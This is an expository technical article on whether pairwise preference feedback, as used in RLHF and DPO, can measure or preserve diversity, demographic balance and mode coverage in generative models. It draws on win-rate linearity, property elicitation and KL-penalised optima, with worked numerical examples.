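# Can pairwise preference feedback capture diversity and mode coverage in generative models?

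## Outputs, distributions and the usual form of preference feedback

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other media in response to a prompt. Language models such as GPT and Llama write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Both rely on chance, so the same prompt can give a different result on each run. Developers commonly refine these models by asking people which of two results is better, then making results like the preferred ones more likely. It is not obvious that this feedback can teach a model variety, or even measure it, because variety is a property of a set of results and the rater compares only two at a time.

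For a given prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every output y that it could produce. These probabilities form the model's output distribution, written π(y|x), and an output, or sample, is one text or image drawn from it. Many properties belong to a single output, such as whether a summary is accurate or how many fingers a hand in a picture has. Distributional properties, such as the share of pictures that show women, belong only to the distribution as a whole. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024) illustrates this with 100 pictures drawn from a pretrained image model for each of two prompts. Only 6 of the pictures for "doctor" showed women, and none of those for "engineer" did, although a picture of a man is a good answer to either prompt.

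### Diversity, balance and coverage

Diversity is how much a model's outputs for the same prompt vary along a chosen axis. Demographic balance is how closely each group's share of the outputs matches a target share. A mode is a distinct kind of output, such as a genre, a solution method or a demographic group. Mode coverage is how many of the modes that should appear do appear, and how often. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few modes.

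A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Li and colleagues describe a set of pictures of white male doctors with different hairstyles, camera angles, lighting and backgrounds. The set is more diverse than one middle-aged doctor repeated in the same pose, but it is still badly unbalanced. Unlike diversity, balance also needs a target. Somebody has to decide whether half the pictures of engineers should show women or whether the share should match some country's workforce, and no measurement of the model can settle that.

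For categories that one can count, a common measure is the Simpson index. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, use it for gender and race in generated pictures. It equals one minus the sum of the squared category shares:

D = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

D is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs fall into different categories. For an even split between men and women, D = 1 − (0.50² + 0.50²) = 0.50. For the 94/6 split among the doctors, D = 1 − (0.94² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.11. For a model that draws only men, D = 0.

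The index D is the same for a 6/94 split as for a 94/6 split, so it does not show which group is scarce. Its maximum also rises with the number of categories (0.50 for two, 0.90 for ten). D also does not track coverage closely. If stories should come in five genres, a model that writes fantasy 96% of the time and each of the other four genres 1% of the time covers all five but scores only 0.08. A model that writes only fantasy and romance, in equal shares, scores 0.50 but covers only two genres.

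More variety is not always better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) points out that even if half of all people believe a misconception, nobody wants a language model to assert it in half of its answers. For factual questions, the aim is a narrow distribution. Low variety is a problem only when a prompt has several good answers and the user, or the public, has an interest in seeing more than one of them.

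### From picks to rewards

Preference training means tuning a model on judgments of which output is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, using simulated robots and Atari games. They wanted to teach behaviour, such as a backflip, that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. They showed contractors two video clips at a time, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer.

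OpenAI applied the same idea to a general-purpose language model in InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Labelers first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then produced several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked them. The developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to tune the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

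Current practice combines preference tuning with other training methods. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it between imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. He credits preference tuning mostly with style and with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. In these areas, several different answers can be equally good. The amount of data has also grown. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million preference pairs.

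A pick records only a win and a loss, and a training algorithm needs a number to maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of output a beating output b depends on the two rewards as follows:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(x, a)) / (exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the output with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. Adding the same amount to the reward of every output for a prompt changes no prediction, because the predictions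 depend only on the gaps.

To fit the reward model, developers adjust it until it assigns high probability to the picks that raters actually made. For a winner w and a loser l the loss is

−log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

which is small when the winner's reward is well above the loser's.

For diversity, the most important detail is that r takes only a prompt and one output, so it cannot reward an output for differing from others the model might have produced. This is also true in the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, although their labelers saw between four and nine outputs at once. The labelers only ranked the outputs by quality. The developers then split each ranking into pairs (6 for four outputs, 36 for nine) and trained the reward model to score each output separately.

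Raters also often disagree. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model treats disagreements as random, whether they come from carelessness or a real difference in taste.

### Tuning the model under a penalty

Once a reward model exists, RLHF looks for the output distribution π with the highest average reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before preference training. With π₀ for the reference model, the objective is

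maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E stands for the average over prompts and the tuned model's outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the same outputs, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. A larger β, as Lambert puts it, keeps the model closer to its starting point, and a smaller one allows it to move further from that point to increase reward.

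Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The reward term is an average, so if two outputs have equal rewards, moving probability from one to the other leaves it unchanged. Only the KL term depends on how the model divides probability between them, and it measures how far that division is from the reference model's. The penalty can therefore protect variety that the reference model already has, but it cannot add any. If the reference model draws 94 men for every 6 women, keeping that split adds nothing to the penalty.

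Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The tuned model multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss on the language model itself:

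−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)))

DPO trains the model to raise the probability of the winner, relative to the reference model, more than that of the loser. The updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Researchers have also adapted DPO to image generators, using an approximation because computing the exact probability of an image would require summing over every sequence of denoising steps that could produce it. DPO changes the computation a great deal, but the feedback still consists of pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

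### Two prompts with no better answer

Wang and colleagues give two prompts for which this feedback has no basis for ranking one good output above another. The first is "a software engineer", given to an image generator. If two pictures are equally well made, the one showing a man is no better than the one showing a woman. The second asks a language model for a random digit from 0 to 9, and 3 is no better an answer than 5. When Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 for random numbers, it returned 7 far more often than the others. A model that always answers 7 has failed at the task, even though each of its answers is a legitimate digit. The word "random" sets the target at a tenth for each digit, which gives a Simpson index of 0.90, whereas "a software engineer" doesn't specify the right proportion of women.

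How such a pair is handled depends on the rating interface. Christiano and colleagues let raters answer "equally good", which they recorded as half a win for each side, or decline to compare, in which case they dropped the pair. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale in early work at Anthropic with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Automated judges can also force a choice. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses an AI judge that can answer only 1 or −1, so no single judgment can be a tie. Developers also often discard ties. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses before running DPO.

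A forced choice between the two engineers has to rest on something other than fit to the prompt, perhaps the lighting or a stereotype. Discarding the pair contributes nothing. Recording a tie is the most faithful option, but even that does not help much. Chen and colleagues show that when the true preference is 50/50, the ideal DPO solution keeps the ratio between the two outputs exactly where the reference model had it. A 94/6 split between men and women therefore stays 94/6, and a surplus of sevens over threes stays too. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on translation and summarisation, adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO did hold the model closer to the reference, but it also hurt performance on the task, which helps explain the habit of discarding them. The person behind the prompt may well want both kinds of answer to turn up over many runs, and none of these labels can record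 that.

Lopsided models also produce few informative pairs. Two pictures drawn independently from the 94/6 model both show men 88% of the time and both show women 0.4% of the time, so the rater sees a man and a woman in only 11% of pairs. This share is the Simpson index again. It falls as the model becomes less balanced, so gender can affect fewer comparisons.

### Three separate questions

Lambert lists as an open problem whether pairwise preferences capture what people prefer in the intended form. For diversity, balance and coverage, this problem splits into separate questions that can have different answers.

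One part of the question is whether the labels contain any information about diversity and mode coverage. If a balanced and an unbalanced model would lead raters to give the same labels, no algorithm could distinguish the models using the labels alone. Whether the labels would differ depends on how raters choose. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) treats the labels as evidence about an underlying distribution, and calls recovering that distribution from pairs very difficult, arguably much more so than estimating it from its own samples.

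The labels alone do not determine how training changes a property such as the gender split. The split can shift even if the labels show no preference for either gender. For example, the reward model may score some lighting or pose more highly, and if that lighting or pose is more common in pictures of men, the share of men rises though no rater preferred men. The KL penalty can also preserve a balance that no label recorded. Finding out which happens requires measuring the split before and after training.

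The last part is whether feedback on several outputs at once does better. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both propose comparing groups of outputs instead of single ones. An improvement would not by itself show that comparing groups caused it. Li and colleagues, for example, could not get balanced groups by ordinary sampling, so they built their winning groups from prompts that named a gender or an ethnicity. Training on those pictures might shift a model's output distribution even if they were presented one pair at a time.

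## What pairwise comparisons can reveal in principle

Suppose raters could answer any number of questions with unfailing care, and nobody trained a model on their answers. There would be no sampling error or effects from training algorithms, leaving only the information in the labels. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that, for each prompt and each pair of different outputs, unlimited labels determine one number, the probability that a rater prefers the first output to the second. A dataset of comparisons also has what the paper calls a comparison distribution, which is how often each pair came up. This depends on how the data were collected, not on raters' tastes.

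### Win rate is an average over outputs

To compare two models, evaluators draw one output from each, ask which is better, and repeat. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which concerns image generators, writes the expected win rate as a double average, over the outputs of one model and over the outputs of the other. If the opponent μ stays fixed, one can take the average over its outputs first. Each output y then has a single score, its average chance of beating whatever the opponent produces:

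v(y) = Σ μ(z) · P(y beats z), summed over the opponent's outputs z

The win rate of a model π is the average of these scores over its own outputs:

W(π) = Σ π(y) · v(y), summed over the model's outputs y

So the win rate is linear in the model's output probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from one story to another changes the win rate by a hundredth of the difference between their scores, regardless of what else the model writes. If a coin flip decides which of two models answers, the combined system's win rate is exactly halfway between theirs.

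A model's diversity cannot be calculated by averaging scores v over its outputs. If one image model always draws a man for "a software engineer" and another always draws a woman, each has a Simpson index of 0, but a model that chooses between them by coin flip has an index of 0.50. When a model has only one possible output, its average is that output's score. To match the index, every score would therefore have to be 0, and then every model would get 0.

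### One story or ten

Suppose model A always generates the same good story, while model B generates ten different stories, each as good as A's and each with probability 0.1. Raters have no reason to prefer either model's story, so the win rate is 50%, even though the Simpson diversity index is 0 for A and 0.90 for B. Collecting more labels cannot reveal the difference, because the true win rate is exactly 50%. Comparing A and B with a third model does not help either. In the Bradley–Terry model, outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to beat any given rival, so A and B have the same win rate against every opponent.

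If the stories differ slightly in quality, the win rate can favour repetition. Suppose A's story is also one of B's ten and has a reward 0.2 higher than the other nine. A's story beats each of those nine 55% of the time, so A's win rate against B is about 54.5%. More generally, because W is an average of scores, some model with a single output always achieves the highest possible win rate against a fixed opponent, so a varied model can at best equal it.

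Win rates can still reveal some diversity despite being linear. Suppose a model can tell only two stories, and raters prefer the first to the second 75% of the time. Against an opponent that always tells the second, a model that tells the first with probability p has a win rate of 0.5 + 0.25p. A win rate of 60% means p = 0.4, which gives a Simpson index of 0.48. This works because raters prefer one story to the other. But people usually want variety among outputs that are equally likely to beat any given opponent. Win rates depend only on the combined probability of such outputs, so adding opponents can't show how the model divides it between them.

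Raters' wishes about the mix of outputs are just as hard to recover. Suppose one rater wants half of the pictures of engineers to show women, and another wants only one in ten to show women. Neither thinks a single picture is better or worse because of the gender it shows. Given equally good pictures of a man and a woman, both raters declare a tie or pick at random, however many pairs they compare. Their labels have identical probabilities, so no statistical method can tell the two raters apart. The labels would differ if the raters instead picked each gender as often as they want to see it. Wang and colleagues treat such wishes as preferences over the joint distribution of several samples, and warn that preferences between single outputs may not generalise to it.

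Some evaluations would not record that these raters were indifferent. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) discards ties and treats this as the best case, because only decisive votes help show which of two models people prefer. That is reasonable for its purpose. But if raters reported a tie every time they compared A's story with one of B's, discarding ties would leave no data.

### When the opponent can change

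The argument from linearity assumes a fixed opponent. Some methods instead look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix of outputs that no other mix beats more than half the time. Pairwise preferences alone can then produce varied outputs. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example with three outputs and three types of people, each type preferring a different output. The types are almost equally common, and a small number ε measures the imbalance. When ε is positive, a reward model scores one output slightly higher than the others, so maximising reward means producing only that output. The equilibrium gives two of the outputs a probability of 1/3 + ε/2 each and the third a probability of 1/3 − ε. For ε = 0.02, that is roughly 34%, 34% and 31%. The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population changes.

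*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) applies the idea without any training. Its Best-of-Nash procedure draws N candidate answers from the reference model, estimates the preference between each pair, and uses linear programming to find the equilibrium mix. The usual alternative, best-of-N, picks the candidate with the highest reward.

The variety in these equilibria comes from conflict among preferences. For three outputs to share a unique equilibrium, majority preferences must form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each output loses to another. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent such a cycle, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* gives this as one reason for working directly with preference probabilities. If one output beats each of the others more than half the time, the equilibrium consists of that output alone.

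Ten equally good stories tie with one another rather than forming a preference cycle. Every mix of them ties with every other mix, so all mixes are equilibria, including the one that always produces the same story. Best-of-Nash could return any of them. The game in *Towards General Preference Alignment* adds a KL penalty for each player, which would select the reference model's own mix. An equilibrium can therefore divide the outputs among people who disagree, but it does not reflect one person's wish to hear different stories on different days.

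### How many outputs a measurement needs

Property elicitation, a branch of statistics, offers a more general explanation of why scores for single outputs miss diversity. A loss function ℓ(r, y) penalises a forecaster's reported number r based on the observation y that follows. The loss elicits a property if, for every distribution under consideration, the report with the lowest expected loss is the true value of that property. Squared error elicits the mean, for example, and absolute error elicits the median. *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (Casalaina-Martin, Frongillo and colleagues, 2017) begins, however, with the well-known fact that no loss that takes one observation elicits the variance.

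Variance and the Simpson index are not elicitable, again because expected loss is linear in the distribution. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, use a test due to Osband. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. The expected loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the two expected losses, so a report that is best for both distributions is also best for the mixture. A quantity that is always 0 has zero variance, as does one that is always 10, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 25. Similarly, the always-man and always-woman models have the same Simpson index, but an even mixture of them has a different one.

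Statisticians usually get around this by asking the forecaster for more numbers, in this case the mean of y and the mean of y². A loss can elicit both, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. Prior knowledge can also help. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that if the mean is known to be zero, the variance is the mean of y², which a loss on one observation can elicit. The negative result therefore depends on how wide a class of distributions one allows.

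Casalaina-Martin and colleagues ask for more observations instead. If y₁ and y₂ are independent draws from the same distribution, half their squared difference, ½(y₁ − y₂)², equals the variance on average. In the even mixture of 0 and 10, half the pairs differ and give 50 each, while the other half give 0, which averages to 25. The loss

ℓ(r, y₁, y₂) = (r − ½(y₁ − y₂)²)²

therefore elicits the variance with a single report.

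For categories, using two draws instead of one reduces the number of reported values much more. The sum of squared probabilities in the Simpson index is the chance that two independent draws match, so with two draws one reported number, r, is enough. The loss is (r − m)², where m is 1 if the draws match and 0 otherwise. With one draw and three or more categories, Casalaina-Martin and colleagues show that any loss requires as many reported numbers as the whole distribution does. For model B's ten stories, that means nine numbers, since the tenth probability follows from the rest. *Multi-Observation Regression* (2018) restates the result with the same counts for one and two draws. Frongillo and Kash find that Shannon entropy, another common measure of diversity, also requires the whole distribution when the loss takes one observation.

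With only two categories, however, the share of one determines the whole distribution, so a loss on single pictures can elicit the share of women, and the Simpson index can be calculated from that share. The lower bounds require reports to be reasonably well behaved. Frongillo and Kash note that otherwise a single real number could encode an entire distribution in its digits, and every property would need only one report.

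Single draws do contain information about diversity, since with enough of them we can estimate the whole distribution and calculate any measure of diversity from it. The difficulty comes from scoring each draw separately and then averaging the scores, as a win rate does.

### Two draws for the same prompt

Casalaina-Martin and colleagues use an example from ecology to illustrate the advantage of two observations. Suppose a researcher wants to know how rainfall affects species diversity. A method that scores one specimen at a time first has to model how the frequency of every species depends on geography. With pairs of specimens, the researcher can directly model the chance that both belong to the same species. Field data may not contain two independent specimens from the same conditions, so the paper proposes combining observations from similar places. Generative models avoid this problem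 because a researcher can run the same prompt twice.

Both draws must come from the same prompt. Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues (2023), in *Elicitability*, describe a related limit for a firm that has a private belief about how often a drug works. Payments based on one patient's result can induce the firm to reveal only the average of its belief. Payments based on two patients' results can also induce it to reveal the variance. The paper is about expert beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to generated pictures. Suppose one model draws only men for half of all engineering prompts and only women for the other half, while a second model draws a man or a woman with equal probability on every prompt. With one picture per prompt, both models give an even split overall. With two pictures per prompt, the genders always match for the first model and match half the time for the second.

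Some distributional properties need more than two draws. Suppose one model writes only fantasy and romance, in equal shares, and another writes fantasy 69% of the time and each of four other genres 7.75% of the time. Two draws match half the time for either model, so the match rate alone is not enough to tell which model covers more genres. Three draws all match 25% of the time for the first model and 33% of the time for the second. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, for three or more categories, using one smooth report to elicit the chance that k draws all match requires k observations.

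### The label discards the match

Preference labels don't record whether two outputs match, which is the information the Simpson index requires. When both outputs come from the same model and prompt, as they did in InstructGPT's rankings, the pair itself contains the two observations needed. If raters said whether the two stories were the same, the share of yes answers would be 100% for model A and 10% for model B, which would give the Simpson indices. But raters say which story is better. When they see the same story twice, they can only guess or declare a tie, and they do the same when they see two different stories of equal quality. The framework of Pukdee and colleagues excludes matching pairs altogether, because it defines preference probabilities only for two different outputs.

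Pairs drawn from two different models are even less useful. Each pair contains only one sample from each model, so the frequency of matches measures how much the models overlap, not how varied either model's outputs are.

Even so, a developer who keeps the outputs can ignore the labels, group the stories by prompt and count them. If nobody filtered the outputs first, these counts give the Simpson index of the model that generated them, as it was at the time of collection. They cannot show whether raters wanted an even split or nine men for every woman.

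Standard reward-model training doesn't use the count either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of the gap between the true and predicted preference probabilities. How often a pair appears affects only its weight. If some reward function fits every preference probability exactly, it minimises the loss whatever the weights are. Suppose one dataset draws evenly on ten equally good stories, while another includes one of them in most of its pairs. With unlimited labels, both datasets lead to the same equal rewards as long as every pair appears at least sometimes, so the difference in the texts' diversity has no effect on the reward.

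*Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) measures the quality of single samples separately from diversity. Four language models judged blinded pairs of generated texts, and their judgments were converted into Elo ratings. Nine people also compared 35-word openings, choosing the more fluent and coherent one or skipping the pair, which left 300 comparisons. The ratings from one of the model judges, Nemotron, had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings. On that basis, the paper supports using suitably large language models to judge the quality of single samples, provided evaluators also measure diversity. It acknowledges that, with only several dozen human comparisons per generator, the agreement can support broad tiers but not a precise ranking.

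Raters can also compare sets of outputs instead of single outputs. Casalaina-Martin and colleagues treat several draws as one draw from a larger space, and Wang and colleagues similarly extend the preference model to groups of outputs. Suppose that each model tells two stories, and that raters always prefer two different stories to the same story twice and otherwise declare a tie. If model A always repeats the same story and model B tells two different stories 90% of the time, B's win rate against A is 0.90 + 0.05 = 95%. This win rate is linear in the probabilities of the sets, but those are products of the output probabilities, so it can reflect diversity. Any model's win rate against A equals 0.5 plus half that model's Simpson index, the probability that its two stories differ. This result assumes that raters want two different stories, which comparisons of single stories could not have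 established.

### The case for win rate as the only evaluation

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that everything in preference learning should be understood through win rate. They prove that win rate is essentially the only way to evaluate a generative model that respects both the preferences in the data and the prevalences (how often each prompt and output occurs). If they are right, an evaluation that ranks model B above model A must violate one of these requirements.

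The proof rests on two premises. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt, a model that always gives the same output, and an opponent that always gives another. In this case, the evaluation must be an increasing function h of the probability that raters prefer the model's output. The second, prevalence-consistency, covers mixtures. If a model behaves like one model with probability a and like another with probability b, its evaluation must be a times the first model's evaluation plus b times the second's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

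Any discrete distribution is a mixture of single outputs, so the second premise extends the simplest case to every model. The evaluation is then the average of h(P(y beats z)) over prompts and over the outputs of both models. When h leaves the probabilities unchanged, this average is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h stretch some differences in preference and compress others, but they act on each comparison before the averaging, so the evaluation stays linear in the model's probabilities, and models A and B tie under every h.

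The concern about prevalence is serious. Zhang and Ranganath describe a case with two acceptable outputs and a third that raters strongly dislike. A model can score well on the DPO loss by ranking the two acceptable outputs correctly, yet produce the third most of the time. The loss does not penalise the third output because the comparison data never included it. Win rate does penalise it, because win rate is calculated from the outputs the model produces.

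But the theorem assumes the linearity that rules out diversity. Zhang and Ranganath defend this assumption by arguing that a nonlinear evaluation weights preferences by a distribution other than the one the model generates from. That is a good objection to a test on outputs from another source, but it does not apply to the Simpson index, which is computed from pairs of outputs drawn from the model itself. The index weights each output exactly as often as the model produces it, so it respects prevalences in the ordinary sense without being linear in them.

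The first premise does not exclude diversity. It applies only to models with a single output, and those all have a Simpson index of 0. Consider an evaluation that adds a bonus for variety:

win rate + λ · (Simpson index, averaged over prompts)

When λ is greater than 0, this agrees with the preference probability in the simplest case. It is linear in the mix of prompts and in the mix of opponents. It breaks only one condition, linearity in the model's own probabilities, so the theorem rules it out only for those who accept that condition.

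Variety matters in Zhang and Ranganath's theorem, but there it means variation in how much raters like the outputs. The theorem covers a model trained to imitate the winners of comparisons between its own outputs. After training, the model's expected win rate against the original model is 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the original model's outputs, of the chance of winning. For ten equally good stories, that variance is zero, so the theorem predicts no improvement.

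They also limit their claim to evaluations "based on preference data alone", so it is consistent with the two-story-model example. Comparisons of single stories give no reason to prefer model B. Somebody who wants variety has to add that aim separately and choose a value for λ. The two models tie at 0.50 with λ = 0, and model B leads by 0.59 to 0.50 with λ = 0.1, though every pairwise label is the same in both cases.

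## What training on pairwise preferences does to the distribution

Pairwise labels often don't determine how varied a model's outputs should be, but training on them still produces a specific distribution. For RLHF and DPO, we can calculate that distribution if we assume that the reward model fits the labels and that training reaches the optimum of its objective. Real training runs meet neither assumption exactly, but the calculation still shows which losses of diversity come from the objective itself and would remain even with perfect training.

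### The optimum under a KL penalty

The first section gave the exact solution of the RLHF objective. With π* for this optimum and π₀ for the reference model, it is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other distribution does as well, express the reward in terms of π*, as DPO does, and put the result into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel and leave

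E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and argues that KL-penalised training is better understood as matching a target distribution than as maximising reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the same view and ask whether the target is diverse in the first place. If it isn't, better optimisation only brings the model closer to a narrow distribution. They compare two outputs at a time, so that Z(x) cancels:

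π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = (π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x)) · exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b)) / β)

Ties leave the 94/6 split between men and women unchanged whether β is 1, 0.1 or 0.001, because equal rewards make the exponential in the formula 1. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about mathematics problems on which every correct answer earns a reward of 1. If the reference model uses one correct method 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal model, and lowering β does not change that ratio.

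Suppose that the reference model writes in styles X and Y equally often, and that 60% of raters prefer X. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.405. The trained model's ratio of X to Y is the exponential of this gap divided by β, which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the ratio is 1.5, so the model writes in X 60% of the time and in Y 40% of the time. At β = 0.1 the ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the split is about 98/2. The Simpson index falls from 0.50 in the reference model to 0.48 at β = 1 and 0.03 at β = 0.1.

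### Amplified majorities

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general version of this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. If a share p of raters prefers one of two outputs, the optimal model produces that output with probability proportional to its reference probability times p to the power 1/β. They report that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises p to a power between 10 and 100. The table shows how often the optimal model produces X when the reference model produces X and Y equally often.

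| Raters who prefer X | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues apply the result to an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. In it, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If these shares are also the Bradley–Terry weights and the reference model gives each answer equal probability, then at β = 0.1 the optimal model recommends a higher minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time.

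They also expect the optimal model to pick one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if raters hardly care which word a sentence uses. Whether it does depends on β. A 51% preference produces only a 60/40 split at β = 0.1 but a 98/2 split at β = 0.01. Exact indifference produces no amplification, but a reward model rarely gives two different texts exactly equal rewards. An accidental gap of 0.04 can reduce variety as much as a real 51% preference.

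Repeated training has a similar effect to a small β. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies what happens when developers use a trained model to generate the next round of preference data or to serve as the next reference model. If each round starts from the previous round's optimum and raters' preferences stay the same, the factors multiply. Ten rounds at β = 1, each making a small change, turn a 60% preference into the same 98/2 split as one round at β = 0.1.

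### Separating the two parts of the penalty

The KL divergence in the penalty is the cross-entropy H(π, π₀) minus the trained model's entropy H(π). The cross-entropy is high when the trained model produces outputs to which the reference model assigns low probability, and the entropy is high when the trained model spreads its probability over many outputs. Because β multiplies the whole divergence, it sets both the penalty for straying from the reference and the reward for variety.

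Slocum and colleagues' remedy, Soft Preference Learning, gives each quantity its own coefficient:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The optimum is now proportional to π₀(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α). Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. With α = 1, a 60% preference between two equally likely styles gives a 60/40 split again, even if β is small.

The change also affects outputs that raters like equally. Treat "man" and "woman" as two single outputs with reference probabilities of 94% and 6%. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal split is about 57/43, even though raters didn't favor "woman". So an entropy bonus, unlike a KL penalty, can add variety that the reference model lacks. But the bonus flattens the distribution over whole texts regardless of their quality. This pushes up the probability of the enormous number of poor texts that the reference model had made rare,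 and only their low rewards counteract it.

Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell when α was high, and that the method worked best somewhere between ordinary training and α = 1. They suggest that label noise is one reason. In HH-RLHF, the human preference dataset they used, raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and much of this may be random error. If so, exaggerating the majority preference removes some of the errors, as taking a vote would.

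The usual way to get more varied text from a trained model is to raise its temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token at each step. Over a long text, a few improbable tokens can ruin the result. Soft Preference Learning instead flattens the distribution over complete texts, so the ranking of texts by probability stays the same. Slocum and colleagues compared the two approaches using the language model Mistral-7B. They generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher temperature. In six of them, it also beat several sampling rules that discard the least likely tokens.

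Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, where concentrating on the most likely method works well. On the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, Soft Preference Learning did better when the model had many attempts, needing 84 to match what DPO achieved with 128. The models were small by current standards, and an AI judge scored two of the three diversity measures, but the results fit the theory that variety hurts performance on a single attempt and helps over many.

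### The reward, the penalty and the direction of KL

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse. The second account is more accurate about the cause, because without a penalty, a model trained on a 60% preference for style X would maximise average reward by always writing in that style. Slocum and colleagues are still right that a single coefficient can't control diversity and closeness to the reference separately. Raising β protects minority tastes, but it also keeps the model closer to the reference, including any imbalance in it.

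When raters prefer the rarer output, the balance between outputs depends heavily on β. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer pictures of women, and the reference split is still 94/6 in favour of men. At β = 1, the optimal model draws women about 9% of the time. At β = 0.1 it draws them 79% of the time, and at β = 0.01 almost always. It draws both equally often only at β ≈ 0.147. GX-Chen and colleagues derived the condition for this crossing point and tested it in a simulation with two good kinds of output, one with a higher reward and the other with a higher reference probability. They predicted that the model's more frequent output would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. A developer who happened to choose the right β would get a balanced model, but another pair of modes for the same prompt would need a different value.

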